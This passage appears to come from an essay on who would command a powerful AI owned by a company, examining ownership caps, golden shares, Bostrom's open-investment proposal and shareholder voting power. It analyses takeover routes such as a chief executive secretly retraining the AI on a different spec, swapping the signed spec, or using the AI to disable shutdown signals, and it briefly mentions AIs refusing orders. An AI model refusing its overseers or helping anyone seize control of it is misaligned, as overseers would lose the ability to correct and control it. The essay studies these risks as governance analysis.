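Every restriction that keeps out a dangerous buyer also makes the current commander harder to replace. Suppose a founding family owns 40% of an AI company and is exempt from a 15% ownership cap, as Woodbridge is at Thomson Reuters. If holders of 80% of the other shares vote in a contested board election, the family's opponents need about 92% of those votes to replace its directors. The cap also prevents any single opponent from buying enough shares to make this much easier.

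A cap that also applied to the family would spread power more widely, but it might leave the managers in charge. If no shareholder can hold more than 15%, few have much reason to pay for a campaign against the managers, and a chief executive who already commands the AI may face little organised opposition. Henry Manne expected takeovers to solve this problem of scattered shareholders.

Lower turnout requirements or an annual vote on the commander would help if shareholders or trustees could still enforce the result, but they would also give a hostile buyer another vote to win. Giving the power of removal to people who cannot sell it, as Anthropic's Class T share does, avoids that problem, though those people may be slow to act or loyal to the commander they are supposed to judge.

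A golden share carries the opposite risk if it covers changes of command. The government could use it to stop a reckless buyer from taking over the AI, but could also use it to stop a board from dismissing a reckless chief executive. That chief executive would then have a strong reason to use the AI for whatever the president wanted.

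## Bostrom's proposal to open ownership of AGI companies to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), who wrote *Superintelligence*, argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI, and so gain some say over what those companies do. Ownership caps and golden shares, by contrast, keep buyers out. His working paper is the fullest case for tradable ownership of AGI, though he calls the model "very imperfect" and doesn't hold it with great conviction.

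### How the company would work

In Bostrom's main example, a company he calls AGI Corp has its legal home in the United States and trades on a stock exchange. Private savers, state funds and charities around the world buy its shares. He would encourage even rival powers to invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country.

AGI Corp might have three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration. He would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. The table assumes the classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the company.

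| Class | Who might hold it | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone in the world | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | Citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | The same citizens, or founders and other "key parties" | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

With these proportions, a buyer could get a majority of the votes with Class C shares worth 0.59% of the company. If AGI Corp were worth $2 trillion, those shares would cost about $12 billion before any premium. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this is close to the worst possible design unless Class C is very hard to sell. The 20% limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares, because investors from one country could own all of Class C and still be far below a limit on shares alone.

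The host government would regulate AGI Corp. It could block unsafe products, halt the development of more advanced models and vet technical staff. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. To get to one, the government might help a company buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. That could reduce racing, but it would also leave a single company for anyone who wanted to buy command of a superintelligence.

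When Bostrom assessed the industry in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public, which has moved the industry closer to his model in how profits are shared, but hardly at all in how votes are.

### Why Bostrom prefers it to a national project

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. First, property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution designed for AGI. Second, share ownership gives powerful people a personal reason to defend the company against seizure and gives rival countries an alternative to hostility. Third, the plan is realistic because it requires little of the people who currently run AI companies and no government money.

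Bostrom mainly compares his proposal with a "Manhattan project for AGI", in which the American government would build the system itself. That would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. The government alone could also approve something dangerous, whereas at AGI Corp either the company or the government could refuse.

In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) compares the same models and adds separate judgements where Bostrom's account has gaps. Algon estimates that the open model would take months to set up, and a national project years. Investors would share in the benefits and control, but Algon names the host government and the heads of the AI labs as those who would control the project. If that is right, an ordinary shareholder would get a share of the profits but little control.

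Bostrom also argues that American property law is more dependable than American promises to other countries. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to keep sharing nuclear technology with Britain after the war, but it cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. But the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and fair payment when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it.

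This protects shareholders' money much better than their votes, because the government can take the company as long as it pays compensation. Bostrom describes how the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized them within a decade. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused to accept because they want the land. Bostrom tells the story as a warning about treaties, but it also shows that money can fail to make up for what was taken. A country that had bought shares to gain a say over a superintelligence might likewise not accept money as a substitute for that say.

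Bostrom therefore suggests physical protection too. AGI Corp could spread its data centres across several countries, or build them to run only while enough countries keep sending a coded signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, no single country could stop the computers, but any six together could. A commander might use the superintelligence to disable this signal system, so the countries would need to install and test it early.

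Whether shares would pacify a rival depends on how much the rival owns. In the earlier example, a state stood to gain $500 billion by sabotaging an AI company. A state that owned the maximum 20% would hold back only if the company were worth more than $2.5 trillion. Bostrom thinks that a shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry less.

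### Whether shareholders are more equal than Americans

Bostrom makes the surprising claim that a company with shareholders around the world would be more equal than a project owned equally by all Americans. He uses the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality. Imagine lining up everyone in the world from the person who owns least to the person who owns most, and plotting how much of the total the poorest 10% own, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the Gini coefficient is

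*G* = 1 − 2*B*.

It is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they own the whole project in equal shares, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 100%. The triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.958. Bostrom rounds this to 0.96.

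For share ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from the figure for all global wealth, about 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth.

The estimate for shares is probably too low. Wealth includes homes and farmland, which belong to many people who have no shares at all. If a fraction *m* of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, the figure for everybody is

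*G* = 1 − *m*(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.8, the worldwide figure would be 0.92 only if 40% of all people, including children, owned shares, directly or through something like a pension fund. If fewer than 21% did, the American project would be the more equal of the two. Bostrom's conclusion could still be right, but it depends on how many people own shares, which his estimate leaves out.

A single figure also doesn't show where the inequality lies. In the American project, 1% of the world's people could own at most 24% of the total. The richest 1% already own almost half of global wealth, and would presumably own at least that much of AGI Corp. The company could therefore be more equal overall than the American project but more concentrated at the very top, where concentration matters most for command.

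Bostrom adds that governments would tax AGI's profits and spend the money on people who own no shares, and that competition between several companies would pass some of the gains to customers. These are good arguments about income, but he concedes when discussing other models that most of the tax would go to the company's home country.

### Why votes do not divide like profits

Bostrom applies his comparison to influence as well as money. However, a shareholder with a 30% stake gets 30% of the dividends but may have no influence.

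An example company has 100 shares, one vote per share and four holders who always vote. A decision needs 51 votes. The table shows each holder's Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often that holder's votes are decisive. Holder A starts with 49 shares and then buys two from D.

| Holder | Shares before | Power before | Shares after | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 50% | 51 | 100% |
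| B | 30 | 16.7% | 30 | 0% |
| C | 15 | 16.7% | 15 | 0% |
| D | 6 | 16.7% | 4 | 0% |
| *Gini coefficient* | *0.36* | *0.25* | *0.39* | *0.75* |

Before the sale, A needs the support of just one other holder to win a vote, and B, C and D can beat A only if all three agree. B, C and D therefore have equal power, although B has five times as many shares as D, and power overall is more equal than ownership. After the sale, A wins every vote alone. The division of profits hardly changes, but the Gini coefficient for power rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the highest possible with four holders.

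A 20% limit would stop any one foreign country from reaching 51%, but three countries could do it together. Low turnout would also reduce the support a country needs from other shareholders. If holders of 60% of the other shares vote in a contested board election, a country with 20% needs only about 29% of their votes to win. Bostrom proposes the limit for foreign investors, so Americans could presumably still own a majority.

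Bostrom's figure for the national project is an equally unreliable measure of influence. Americans might own the project equally, but a president would command it between elections. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, though he was vice president, didn't learn of it until after Franklin Roosevelt died.

AGI Corp could stop a majority shareholder from deciding everything by adding a second kind of vote. Intelsat, an international body that built a satellite network from the 1960s, gave its member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and use of it, but it also had a second chamber in which every country had one vote. If AGI Corp needed both kinds of majority to change who commands the AI, a buyer could not get command with money alone. Bostrom thinks a full treaty organisation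 would take too long to set up, but a company could write a second vote into its charter.

### The poor, the founders and the pressure for speed

Bostrom accepts that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. But he argues that they would probably have even less under a national project or a private company, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. These shares could bring them meaningful income, but would give them influence only if no single bloc had a majority.

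Wei Dai, who once turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, objects that the plan rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that they followed the rules of the time, and that societies should be reluctant to confiscate property afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. Such taxes would reduce founders' wealth more than their power, because founders lose votes only if they have to sell shares to pay the tax. Giving them Class C shares would increase their votes enormously.

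Other critics expect shareholders to push for speed over safety. Bostrom relies on the government's power to refuse, and on the possibility that a single company without close rivals could pause. But he admits that regulators would struggle to keep up with a fast-moving technology. In that case, he writes, much would depend on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions". This is a large concession, because he gives no reason to expect the highest bidder to be wise.

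Some critics doubt that the American government could credibly promise to leave AGI Corp alone. According to Algon, Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial commitments. This demand is weak evidence that the government would keep such a promise, because a government can pay its debts on time and still take over a company it considers a threat to national security.

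One commenter warned that the people inside the company who build a superintelligence could make it serve them instead of the shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials in a government project might do the same. He is right, but that doesn't help a shareholder who wants to know whether the vote they paid for will still count.

### Whether officers would still obey a shareholder vote

Suppose AGI Corp's shareholders elect a new board, and the board dismisses the chief executive, whose orders the superintelligence follows. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post that started a long debate, argues that the chief executive would not step down just because the board had a legal right to insist. Property lasts only while someone powerful enough upholds it. The Aztecs, for example, had plenty of gold, but the Spanish took it. Much of the post concerns AIs that refuse orders, but this part of the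 argument also applies to an obedient AI.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued in the same debate that ordinary institutions would survive. He expects companies to keep training their models to follow a *spec*, a published document describing how the model should behave, and thinks it would probably require the AI to defer to some kind of corporate board. A chief executive who wanted sole command would have to rewrite the spec in public or secretly train the AI on a different one. Secret training would require loyal, extremely skilled researchers and months without a leak to the government. Alexander doubts that Sam Altman has that much control over OpenAI's staff, since members of its earlier safety teams criticised him, left and founded competitors.

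His opponents replied that Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key positions, and that a chief executive could do the same gradually through appointments that each look harmless. Another commenter imagined a chief executive who keeps the digital key used to certify the official spec and replaces the document at the last moment.

Much of this disagreement is about the chance of success. Let *F* be the fortune that a dismissed chief executive keeps by leaving quietly, *W* the value to that person of keeping command for good, and *p* the chance that defying the board succeeds. If failure would cost the whole fortune, a purely selfish chief executive leaves when

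*F* > *pW*.

A chief executive with a fortune of $100 billion leaves if command is worth $1,000 billion (*W*) and the chance of success (*p*) is below 10%. Alexander thinks *p* is small because so many people would have to help. His opponents think *W* is enormous and few helpers are needed. Both could be right at different times, because *p* could rise quickly once the AI can do the researchers' work, and a vote held a year later might then not remove anybody.

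### Whether property law would last

Shareholders might keep their dividends even if they lost all influence over the AI. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to keep increasing inequality, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, calls it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence. He adds that the heavy wealth taxes Trammell and Patel propose would themselves be a mild form of disregard for property rights.

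Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that property could last because taking it from others is unattractive even when it is easy, since everybody fears being next. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that AIs with property of their own would have the same reason not to rob people. The argument works best when several parties are strong enough to threaten one another. Someone who commands the only superintelligence has little reason to fear being next, so the argument supports the version of Bostrom's proposal with several companies much more than the version with one.

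Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that rich countries still support elderly and disabled people whose work the economy doesn't need. Institutions can therefore protect people who have little bargaining power. But they also see why people might want a stronger guarantee, and consider giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines. Like Bostrom's coded signals, these would let owners exert some control without waiting for a court, though a switch that can stop vital equipment is dangerous.

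Even the hopeful side of the debate over *On Owning Galaxies* does not promise that shareholders would command a superintelligence. Alexander quoted the ending of *AI 2027* to show that wealth could survive. In that ending, people with the right investments become billionaires and trillionaires, but they all rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he hopes people will redesign their institutions with the help of superintelligent advisers. But whoever commands the AI at that point could prevent any redesign, so the earlier arrangements may determine what follows.

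A board could make shareholders' voting power more durable by building it into the AI's settings while the board still controls them. The AI would take orders only from people appointed by the lawfully elected board, and would stop obeying an officer as soon as the board dismissed them. The directors might then refuse to hold another election, so the AI would also have to check the result of each annual vote and reject a forged one. If this worked, a dismissed chief executive could not use the AI to stay in power, but a hostile buyer with 51% of the votes could reliably take command of it.
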